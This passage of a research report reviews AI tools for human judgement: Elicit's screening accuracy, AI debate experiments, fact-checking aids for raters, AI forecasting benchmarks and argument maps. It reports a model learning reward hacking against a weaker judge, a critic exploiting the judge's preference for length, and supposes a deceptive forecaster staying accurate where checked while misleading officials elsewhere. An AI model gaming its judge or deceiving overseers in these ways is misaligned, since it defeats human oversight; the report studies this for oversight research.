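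Most of these failures happened at the stage that users were least able to inspect, which matters for Ought's idea. Elicit first picks the 500 papers it rates as most relevant, then screens them in a table with a column for each criterion. Users can check the table, but Lau and Golder found the first stage less transparent than an ordinary database search. Across the four reviews, Elicit missed 125 studies. It left 91 of them out of the 500, although most of those were in the database it was searching, and wrongly screened out the other 34.

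Elicit does better at extracting information from papers that users supply. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared Elicit's entries with those of human reviewers for seven kinds of information from 20 randomised trials. Only 4.3 percent of Elicit's entries contradicted the human ones, but another 45.7 percent left out something important. For treatment effects, which most readers would care about most, 19 of the 20 entries were incomplete. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* reports a more favourable result, with Elicit capturing all the relevant data in 80 of 90 extractions. Its extractions were complete in every case for study design, but in only 22 of 30 cases for information specific to each review.

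More recent evidence is limited but encouraging. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a 2026 review that used Elicit in late 2025, reports that Elicit's output differed from the human reviewers' in 3 of 15 studies, affecting about 0.9 percent of all entries. The comparison was a by-product of the review, not a dedicated test of Elicit.

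According to the diet review, Elicit ran mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and chose a model for each task without letting the user control the choice. Elicit can break a task into visible steps, but it does not decide how those companies train their models, and Ought's strongest arguments were about training. Ought's alignment purpose survived in Elicit mainly as a way of designing a product that helps researchers check some of the AI's work. Others largely took over the experiments on whether people can judge reasoning they don't fully understand.

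### Two AI systems before a judge

Many of those later experiments use AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. (Christiano was also one of the Ought directors who approved the sale to Elicit.) Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Developers could use the judge's decisions to train the systems.

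In a debate about iron supplements, one AI system might cite a trial in which the supplements greatly reduced tiredness. The other could quote a passage showing that all the participants had severe anaemia. The judge would only have to check that passage and decide whether it matters, without reading the literature on iron. Supporters of debate expect the truth to have an advantage because an opponent needs to find only one flaw to expose a false account. They also expect debate to keep working as AI improves, since a more capable deceiver would face a more capable critic.

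Both expectations could fail. A judge might not recognise a good rebuttal, or might prefer the more confident speaker. A dishonest debater could also make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and some have designed more complicated forms of debate to deal with it.

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had not read. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024 in experiments where debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. But a Google DeepMind team found in 2024 that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer without one.

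Two newer experiments tested debate on people who already had opinions. Both compared it with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied disputed claims about COVID-19. The researchers chose 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges held mainstream views of the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. They assessed 121 claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them. Each judge took part in several sessions, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

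Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They divided 507 people among five conditions, including debate, consultancy and group discussion. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again.

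| Experiment | Form of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, and a single adviser did not. The 16-point increase in the newer experiment probably overstates the benefit, though. The debate group happened to start below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some improvement was likely anyway. It finished only nine points above the group with one adviser. The pandemic experiment is more convincing because its two groups started at nearly the same level.

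It also shows how a single adviser does harm. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent were still right at the end. When they started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75 percent changed their minds. Advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, but not by enough to protect people from an adviser that was often wrong. Real chatbots are right much more than half the time on most questions, so these results are weak evidence of how useful chatbots are on average. But they suggest that many people could not tell when their adviser was wrong, which is the problem of epistemic dependence.

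Judges with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in only 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancies. Sceptics and mainstream judges each gained about seven percentage points from debate. But the judges remained overconfident. The Brier score for their confidence was 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent, and a clearly worse 0.335 after consultancies.

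Carro and colleagues also looked at whether groups did better than individuals. After reading the debates, groups that combined their members' votes, giving more weight to confident members, were right 65 percent of the time. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy. Confidence was some guide to accuracy, since people who were at least 75 percent sure after the debate were right 74 percent of the time.

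Results were less consistent when AI models acted as judges. With no opinions planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, although the fall could have been chance. Panels of copies of one model tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. This fits Goldman's warning that agreement between advisers who are not independent adds little evidence.

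### Training debaters to win

The debaters in these two experiments followed instructions to argue a side, but their developers had not trained them to win debates. Systems trained through debate would practise against the same judge many thousands of times and might discover its weaknesses.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI model as the judge. They trained a stronger model to solve hard mathematics problems, while a weaker one read each solution and decided whether the answer was correct. The stronger model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose as its accuracy fell, a problem known as reward hacking. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic of the solutions. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured a solution, the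 solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded it using the real answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the small gain in peak accuracy less important than the model staying near its peak. A developer without the real answers would not know when to stop training.

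The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to at most 150 words, which also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated mistakes. They think training through debate will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. Human judges also have weaknesses that debaters could learn to exploit, so the human experiments with untrained debaters may make debate look safer than it would be after training.

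### Which help misled human raters

Companies also pay people to rate AI answers and use the ratings to train and test their models. As the answers get harder to check, these raters need help from AI. Google DeepMind warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of involving a person.

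In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this risk on factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common verdict. Over 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, while individual people working without it were right 75.1 percent of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, combining several human ratings of each sentence gave more accurate verdicts than the AI did.

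The researchers then concentrated on those doubtful sentences. They gave nine groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output and left a tenth without help, with about 72 people in each group. The results depended heavily on what people saw:

- Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right, reaching 86 percent. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help.
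- A verdict with a confidence score also led raters to accept wrong answers. The verdict alone had a similar but weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.
- Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations improved from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0 percent, about the same as the 61.5 percent for people with no help.
- Raters who saw two opposing cases, as in a short debate, did no better and no worse than those with no help.

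Only the quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. The AI was useful for finding evidence, but raters judged doubtful sentences better when they had to draw the conclusion themselves. They relied too much on the AI's verdicts, even though the tool displayed warnings in several places that its evidence and verdicts could be wrong. Explanations and confidence scores, which are meant to help users judge an AI's answer, seem to have made wrong answers more convincing here.

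The failure of debate in this test is weaker evidence. The fact-checker had not learned to argue both sides, and the two cases together were twice as long as any other form of help, so raters may have ignored them.

The most accurate system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise took a majority vote among people who had seen the quotations. It was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. The gain might be smaller elsewhere, because the raters may have been more practised by then and the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on.

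Practice also changed which kinds of help worked. In a later round, the accuracy of individual raters working without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The quotations no longer gave raters a significant advantage, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate on the doubtful sentences. A company that tested its tool only on beginners could therefore give experienced staff a tool that made their work worse.

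### What would carry over to a public tool

The finding about quotations should carry over best to ordinary users, because they also need to check factual statements by AI and the participants were online recruits with no special training in fact-checking. A public fact-checker could give a verdict when its confidence is high and show only sources and quotations otherwise. This would work only if its confidence were a good guide to its accuracy, and a deceptive system could report high confidence in false answers.

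Members of the public also have less reason to read the evidence than raters, who are paid to reach a judgment. Many users want a quick answer and may prefer a rival tool that gives one. Debate takes even more time. Sessions in the COVID-19 experiment lasted about 11 minutes each, far longer than most people would spend on a claim they saw online. An official with 30 days to advise on releasing an AI model could easily spare that time. Debate therefore seems better suited to a few important decisions than to a mass audience, even though it helped people on both sides of a public controversy.

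Voting worked better than discussion among the human judges, so a public tool with many users could collect their judgments separately and combine them. The results on training debaters are mainly useful to AI developers. They come from an AI judge working on mathematics problems with known answers, and users of a public tool would not train the model behind it.

Quotations help people check the sources a tool shows them, but the tests of Elicit point to a remaining risk that people won't notice the sources it failed to find. For an important question, they would also need to run a separate search.

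Developers could also test a public tool for harm before releasing it. In his 2024 piece for Forethought, Finnveden suggested checking whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after talking to an AI about related topics. If they consistently do worse, the AI is probably misleading them, however accurate it is on its own. The experiments with a single adviser came close to this test, using only a few hundred people and a set of questions with known answers.

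## AI forecasters and forecasting assistants

The experiments with debate and quotations needed questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Forecasting tools address questions that nobody can answer yet, but anyone can check the forecasts later. AI forecasters can therefore build the kind of track record that Goldman thought a novice could rely on. In 2026, the best of them roughly matched the best human forecasters.

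### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters consist of a general model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, inside a scaffold that guides it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes trying one made by the company FutureSearch. Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, because some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (separate runs of a model, each working on part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it estimated the probability at 7 percent and listed 212 sources. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

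A typical system goes through these steps:

1. It reads the question and the exact conditions under which the answer will count as yes.
2. It splits the question into smaller ones, searches for news and data on each, and discards what is out of date or irrelevant.
3. It looks for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. If a government has called early elections in 3 of the last 30 years, an estimate for next year might start at 10 percent.
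4. It makes several separate estimates, often using models from different companies.
5. It takes the median of the estimates, or has another model read the reasoning behind each one and settle on a number.
6. It corrects for habitual errors. If events it called 70 percent likely have happened 78 percent of the time, the scaffold raises later forecasts of 70 percent to match.

Search seems to matter a great deal for accuracy. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that one system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without search. Good searches can take ingenuity. In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people whose forecasting bots had won prizes. One bot answered a question about a number of cities by taking an image of the relevant website and counting the dots on it. The interviews also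 showed that builders frequently added complicated features that did not help.

Combining estimates helps most when they come from different sources. In Schneider and Schramm (2025), *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's reasoning, and forecast again. Accuracy improved by about 4 percent when the three models came from different companies and had the same information, but it did not improve when they were copies of one model. Goldman's calculation would predict this, since a copy's agreement adds no evidence.

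### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score for a single yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 or 0. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

The formula rewards people for giving the probability they really believe. If the true chance of an event is q, the score that a forecaster should expect is

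(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when p equals q. If the true chance is 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 percent should expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 90 percent should expect 0.25. The second part is uncertainty that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster cannot remove. It is larger for a close election than for tomorrow's sunrise, so comparing two forecasters' scores makes little sense unless they answered the same questions or the comparison adjusts for difficulty.

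### Catching up with the best human forecasters

Earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters mostly relied on events that had already happened. Researchers asked a model to forecast as if it did not know the outcome, but it is hard to keep the outcome from a model that can search the web. ForecastBench avoids this problem by using only questions about future events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, ForecastBench is the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters.

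The benchmark has two kinds of questions. A program writes "dataset questions" from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. "Market questions" come from four forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Developers may submit systems that use any tools and scaffolds. Each system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, so that enough questions have answers.

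In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best was from Cassi AI, closely followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

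A statistically indistinguishable result does not rule out a real difference in accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41 percent of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15 percent. The institute wrote only that parity was likely.

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports forecasting scores on an index where perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50 percent scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general models with no special tuning a little over 61. A forecaster who gave a probability of 68.9 percent to everything that went on to happen would also score 68.9. Superforecasters and the best AI systems therefore did much better than guessing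 but remained far from perfect foresight.

The comparison's main weakness is its human baseline. The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer and perhaps harder questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better than individuals. Both points are fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' forecasts.

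Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems do much more than copy market prices. ForecastBench can give a system the current market price along with the question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none had clearly beaten the market price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The 527 included the superforecasters, so the result does not show that superforecasters are better than the AI systems. But a forecaster that repeats the market price adds no information, like Goldman's second adviser who always agrees with the first. It would be little help to an official whose question has no market.

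Metaculus runs a more demanding comparison in some respects. In its Spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 questions that bots also answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. They could not see the bots' forecasts, and the bots could not see theirs. For a yes-or-no question on which the answer was yes, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the bots' score as

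100 × ln(b / h),

where b is the bot team's probability and h is the human team's. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans did better.

| Tournament | Average score of the top bots against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
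| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave a 49 percent probability to outcomes to which the professionals gave 60 percent, and −0.26 if they gave 59.8 percent. The professionals' remaining lead could easily be due to chance, as Wilson (2026) points out in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The best individual professionals may still have an edge, because four of the ten ranked above every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the top ten bots.

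AI systems also enter the Metaculus Cup, an open competition whose entrants are mostly people. In the spring 2026 cup, a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August, with the summer cup still in progress, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks the two are close, but considers the cups a less rigorous test than a direct contest between teams.

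Together, the benchmark, tournament and cup results are good evidence that AI had roughly matched top forecasters by the second half of 2026, at least on questions that resolve within a few months, but they do not show that AI had overtaken them.

### Who would have built them anyway

General models are close behind specialised systems. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best bot with a plain 30-line prompt came 18th out of 173. It searched the news, made five forecasts with the same instructions and combined them. A similar bot had come second out of 96 a year earlier, so scaffolds had become more useful. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. By November 2026, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put the lag at about six months and expected general models to match top humans by the end of the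 year.

This suggests that a donor who paid for a better general forecaster would have given users better forecasts at most six to nine months sooner. The gain might have been even smaller, because others were already building the specialised systems. Preseen, FutureSearch and Mantic are all companies, and hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in the spring tournament. People can also profit from accurate forecasts. One founder told Alexander that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi over seven months. 80,000 Hours had expected traders to build such tools without help from donors, and this appears to have happened.

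The case for outside help is stronger for measurement. A company that trades on its forecasts has little reason to publish their accuracy and may prefer to keep it secret. Without ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments, an official would have to rely on sellers' claims. Outsiders can also test forecasters on questions that are useful for decisions but don't interest traders.

### Questions about what would happen if

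An official deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how likely a serious cyberattack is if the model comes out now, and how likely it is if the release waits. Several companies already sell such conditional forecasts, but their accuracy is uncertain. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there, who were preparing a new test, thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

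Prediction markets provide few forecasts on conditional questions to compare an AI's forecasts with, because such a market has to return everyone's money if the condition is not met, and few people want to trade on those terms. Companies therefore have less feedback to train on, and users have less of a track record to consult.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can point to the wrong decision. Suppose that out of 100 new AI models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are fairly safe. The government is good at telling them apart, so it delays 16 of the dangerous models and only 8 of the safe ones. Suppose also that a delay halves the chance of a serious incident:

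| | Chance of an incident without a delay | Chance of an incident with a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 40% | 20% |
| Fairly safe model | 4% | 2% |
| All models in that group | 6% | 14% |

In a hypothetical example, the government mostly delays dangerous AI models, and the delays prevent half of the incidents those models would otherwise have. An AI forecaster that knew only whether a model had been delayed would be right to give delayed models a 14 percent chance of an incident and other models a 6 percent chance. An official who saw these forecasts might wrongly conclude that delays cause incidents.

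The official needs a causal forecast, which estimates what difference the delay itself would make. One approach is to ask about many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too much work for a human team but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, according to Alexander, but no studies show how well it works. The method also depends on including the circumstances that matter. In the invented example, a forecaster that left out whether the model was dangerous could get the wrong answer even after considering a thousand other combinations.

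Causal forecasts are hard to score because we can observe only one course of events. If an official delays a release, nobody will see what would have happened without the delay. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and replay it as often as they like to see how the outcomes differ. The results could show whether AI systems can distinguish causes from associations at all, though success in a game would not prove that a system could forecast the effects of a safety rule.

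This gap also limits how much an official can rely on a good track record. A system could earn trust by answering thousands of questions about share prices and elections well, then give bad advice about a choice when nobody will see how the alternative would have turned out. If the system had goals of its own, it could stay accurate on every question people could check while misleading them on the rest.

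### Forecasting AI progress

Forecasts of AI itself have been unusually poor. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI about a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that in September OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI agents, to the problem about the equations of fluid flow.

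A forecast of 5 percent scores 0.90 when the event happens, close to the worst possible score of 1. A single miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since about one in twenty events with a 5 percent chance should happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, though Alexander notes that some experts think there is no special problem with AI to explain.

One possible cause is the standard advice on how to forecast. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus reminds them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for most subjects, and 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved as no. But in a field that has been changing rapidly, the same habit could make forecasters too cautious.

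Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, gives a more favourable account of forecasts about AI's capabilities. Nardo looked back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots turning into agents, held up well, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. For example, Kokotajlo expected a much larger surge in AI propaganda than occurred. Nardo credits the technical successes to people who took steady trends on graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction.

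The two accounts are compatible because they concern different people using different methods. Forecasters who start from the status quo can underestimate AI, while a few specialists who extend trends get it roughly right. In October 2025, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in its ForecastBench results and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. It announced probable parity four months before the estimated date, well within the range.

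Nardo's point about politics is also bad news, because much of what happens next depends on whether the US and China negotiate, how the public responds to accidents, and what governments do about lost jobs, none of which follows from a trend in computing power. An official would need good forecasts of both the technology and the response to it.

Mistakes about AI progress matter more for this strategy than any other kind of forecasting error. Finnveden's case for epistemic tools depends on the claim that powerful people underestimate the risk from AI. If an AI forecaster also expects dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they will, consulting it could confirm their mistake. An excellent record on elections and interest rates would make this worse by giving them a good reason to believe the forecast. Lange advised against deferring to a system on questions outside the field in which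 it has proved itself. Officials are likely to overlook that AI progress is outside that field, because a question about next year's AI models looks much like any other forecasting question.

The people most willing to act on forecasts are also the most exposed to forecasting errors. Alexander thinks it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously but easy to persuade people in AI safety, who could quickly use automated forecasts in policy work and grant decisions. Their questions would mostly be about AI. If an automated forecast put some capability five years away and it arrived in one, they could spend most of that year preparing for the wrong problem.

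### Whether assistants make people better forecasters

All of these results concern machines that forecast alone. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, ran a randomised trial to find out whether an AI assistant improves people's own forecasts. In the trial, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an assistant as they worked. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three versions:

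- a GPT-4 Turbo model with instructions to reason as superforecasters do;
- the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates;
- an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts, for the control group.

People who used either GPT-4 assistant were between 24 and 28 percent more accurate than the control group. One question produced extreme results that strongly affected the comparison. Without it, the good assistant raised accuracy by 41 percent and the biased one by 29 percent. The researchers had not planned to exclude that question, so the good assistant's advantage is less certain than the finding that both helped.

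They also tested whether the assistants helped weaker forecasters more than stronger ones, whether the benefit depended on how hard the question was, and whether the assistants made the group's combined forecast worse by making everyone think alike. The results did not consistently support any of these hypotheses.

Surprisingly, an assistant designed to give bad advice did nearly as well as one designed to give good advice. If people had benefited mainly by learning to start from base rates and consider both sides, an assistant that neglected base rates should have been much less useful. A simpler explanation is that the assistants supplied a plausible number. Someone who is asked how many passenger flights take off worldwide each day may not know whether the answer is ten thousand or a million. Even an overconfident assistant's figure could be far closer than their own guess, and moving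 towards it would make them more accurate without improving their reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that people noticed the biased assistant was overconfident and discounted its advice, which would be a success for human judgment. Or the instructions may not have made GPT-4 Turbo much worse. The trial's results don't distinguish between these explanations, because the control group had both a weaker model and no numbers. A fourth group that got evidence and base rates from GPT-4 Turbo, but no forecast, would have helped. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, help of roughly that kind worked best for beginners, while verdicts led them to accept wrong answers.

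The result also provides little evidence about deception. The biased assistant was generally careless but, unlike the one in the adversarial experiment Finnveden proposed, was not designed to push people towards a particular false belief. The trial did not test whether people forecast better once they no longer had the assistant.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger competition with more committed forecasters, in which 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months. Some could see predictions from statistical models, and others saw only historical data. Skilled forecasters with access to the predictions did better than those without, so the benefit is not limited to people who know nothing about a subject. But this study also compares people who have help with people who do not, which leaves open whether the forecasters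 improved on the models' predictions.

### When two heads are worse than one

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 comparisons, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

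The result depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another on identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People who know a subject well can apparently tell when to overrule a machine, while those who know it less well often overrule it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong.

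Losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, and forecasting is such a task. For example, suppose an AI forecaster correctly puts an event's chance at 80 percent, and an official who finds this too high lowers it to 60 percent. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20. If the official had good information that the AI lacked, the same change could improve the forecast. Whether such changes help overall depends on how well the official can tell these cases apart.

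The experiments predate the AI forecasters of 2026, but the pattern does not favour human involvement now. On ForecastBench, the best AI systems do considerably better than ordinary people, so an official with no forecasting experience is like the people who judged hotel reviews. The official would probably forecast better with the AI than without it, and better still by accepting its forecast unchanged, at least on the kinds of question where it has a good track record.

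In the spring tournament, professional forecasters beat the bots on 64 percent of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by larger margins. The two teams seem to make different mistakes, so combining their forecasts should help, even if no one judges whether the bots are right. Suppose a person says 60 percent, an AI says 80 percent, and the event happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the midpoint forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. The midpoint of two forecasts never scores worse than the average of their two scores, though it can score worse than the better forecaster.

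In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own forecasts. The models became between 17 and 28 percent more accurate, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still.

Comparisons between people and machines are also becoming less clear. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that human forecasters, including professionals, now use AI models too. If so, the near-tie in 2026 was partly between AI systems working alone and experts working with AI, and the experts' own contribution might be smaller than their scores suggest.

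### What a person still has to do

If an AI alone forecasts as well as the best human forecasters, a forecasting tool mostly gives people better information rather than strengthening their reasoning. That can be valuable, just as a weather forecast is useful to someone who knows no meteorology. Alexander points out that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An official can now put dozens of questions to an AI forecaster in an afternoon.

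Relying on such a forecast is a milder form of dependence than relying on an AI's opinion about ethics, because anyone can check how often the system has been wrong before, even if the official cannot tell whether a given forecast is wrong. But that record covers only short-term questions with clear answers, and decisions about AI depend on conditional, causal and AI-related questions. For those, the official still needs to judge the reasoning behind the forecast.

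People who get a forecast from an AI instead of making their own may also miss some of the benefits of forecasting. Harford argues that much of its value lies in the process, which makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. He cites work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. An organisation could keep some of these benefits by having its staff write down their own forecasts before they see the AI's, then look into the largest disagreements. It could also score both sets of forecasts later to see whether staff were adding anything.

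A probability alone gives a decision-maker little to work with. De Neufville observes that people who have to act need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. For example, an official who learns that there is a 7 percent chance of a serious incident needs to know which assumptions the estimate depends on and which of them a safety rule could change. The AI forecaster can list its reasons and its 212 sources, but someone still has to work out which of them support the conclusion.

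## Argument maps and the Future of Life Foundation's evidence competition

An argument map can help with that last job because it shows which claims support or attack which others. If it also links each claim to its source, a reader who doubts the conclusion can follow one line of argument to the evidence and ignore the rest.

Take the disputed question of whether eggs are bad for the heart. A small map might contain the following, with invented numbers for how strong each statement seems on its own:

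- Claim: eating an egg a day does not raise a healthy adult's risk of heart disease (0.5).
  - Support: large studies that followed people for years found no more heart disease among those who ate about an egg a day (0.8).
  - Attack: eggs contain a lot of cholesterol, and cholesterol in the blood contributes to heart disease (0.4).
  - Attack: other studies did find more heart disease among people who ate more eggs (0.5).

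Maps usually have more levels than this. Someone might answer the last objection by pointing out that people who eat a lot of eggs may also eat a lot of bacon. That reply belongs under the objection, because it weakens one study's finding but isn't evidence that eggs are harmless. Readers of an essay can easily lose track of this difference.

### Turning a map into a number

Software can calculate how strong a claim is given the arguments for and against it. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) defines the kind of map this requires, called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. The map contains arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and a starting strength between 0 and 1 for each argument. No argument can both attack and support the same claim.

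A common method is DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues published in 2016. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) gives the rule in full. It first combines all the attackers of a claim into one force, and all its supporters into another. For arguments with strengths x₁ to xₖ, the combined force is

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₖ),

or 0 if there are no arguments on that side. If s is the claim's starting strength, A the combined attack and S the combined support, its final strength is

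s + (1 − s)(S − A) when support is stronger,

s − s(A − S) when attack is stronger,

and simply s when they are equal. Support therefore moves the claim part of the way from where it started towards 1, and attack moves it part of the way towards 0.

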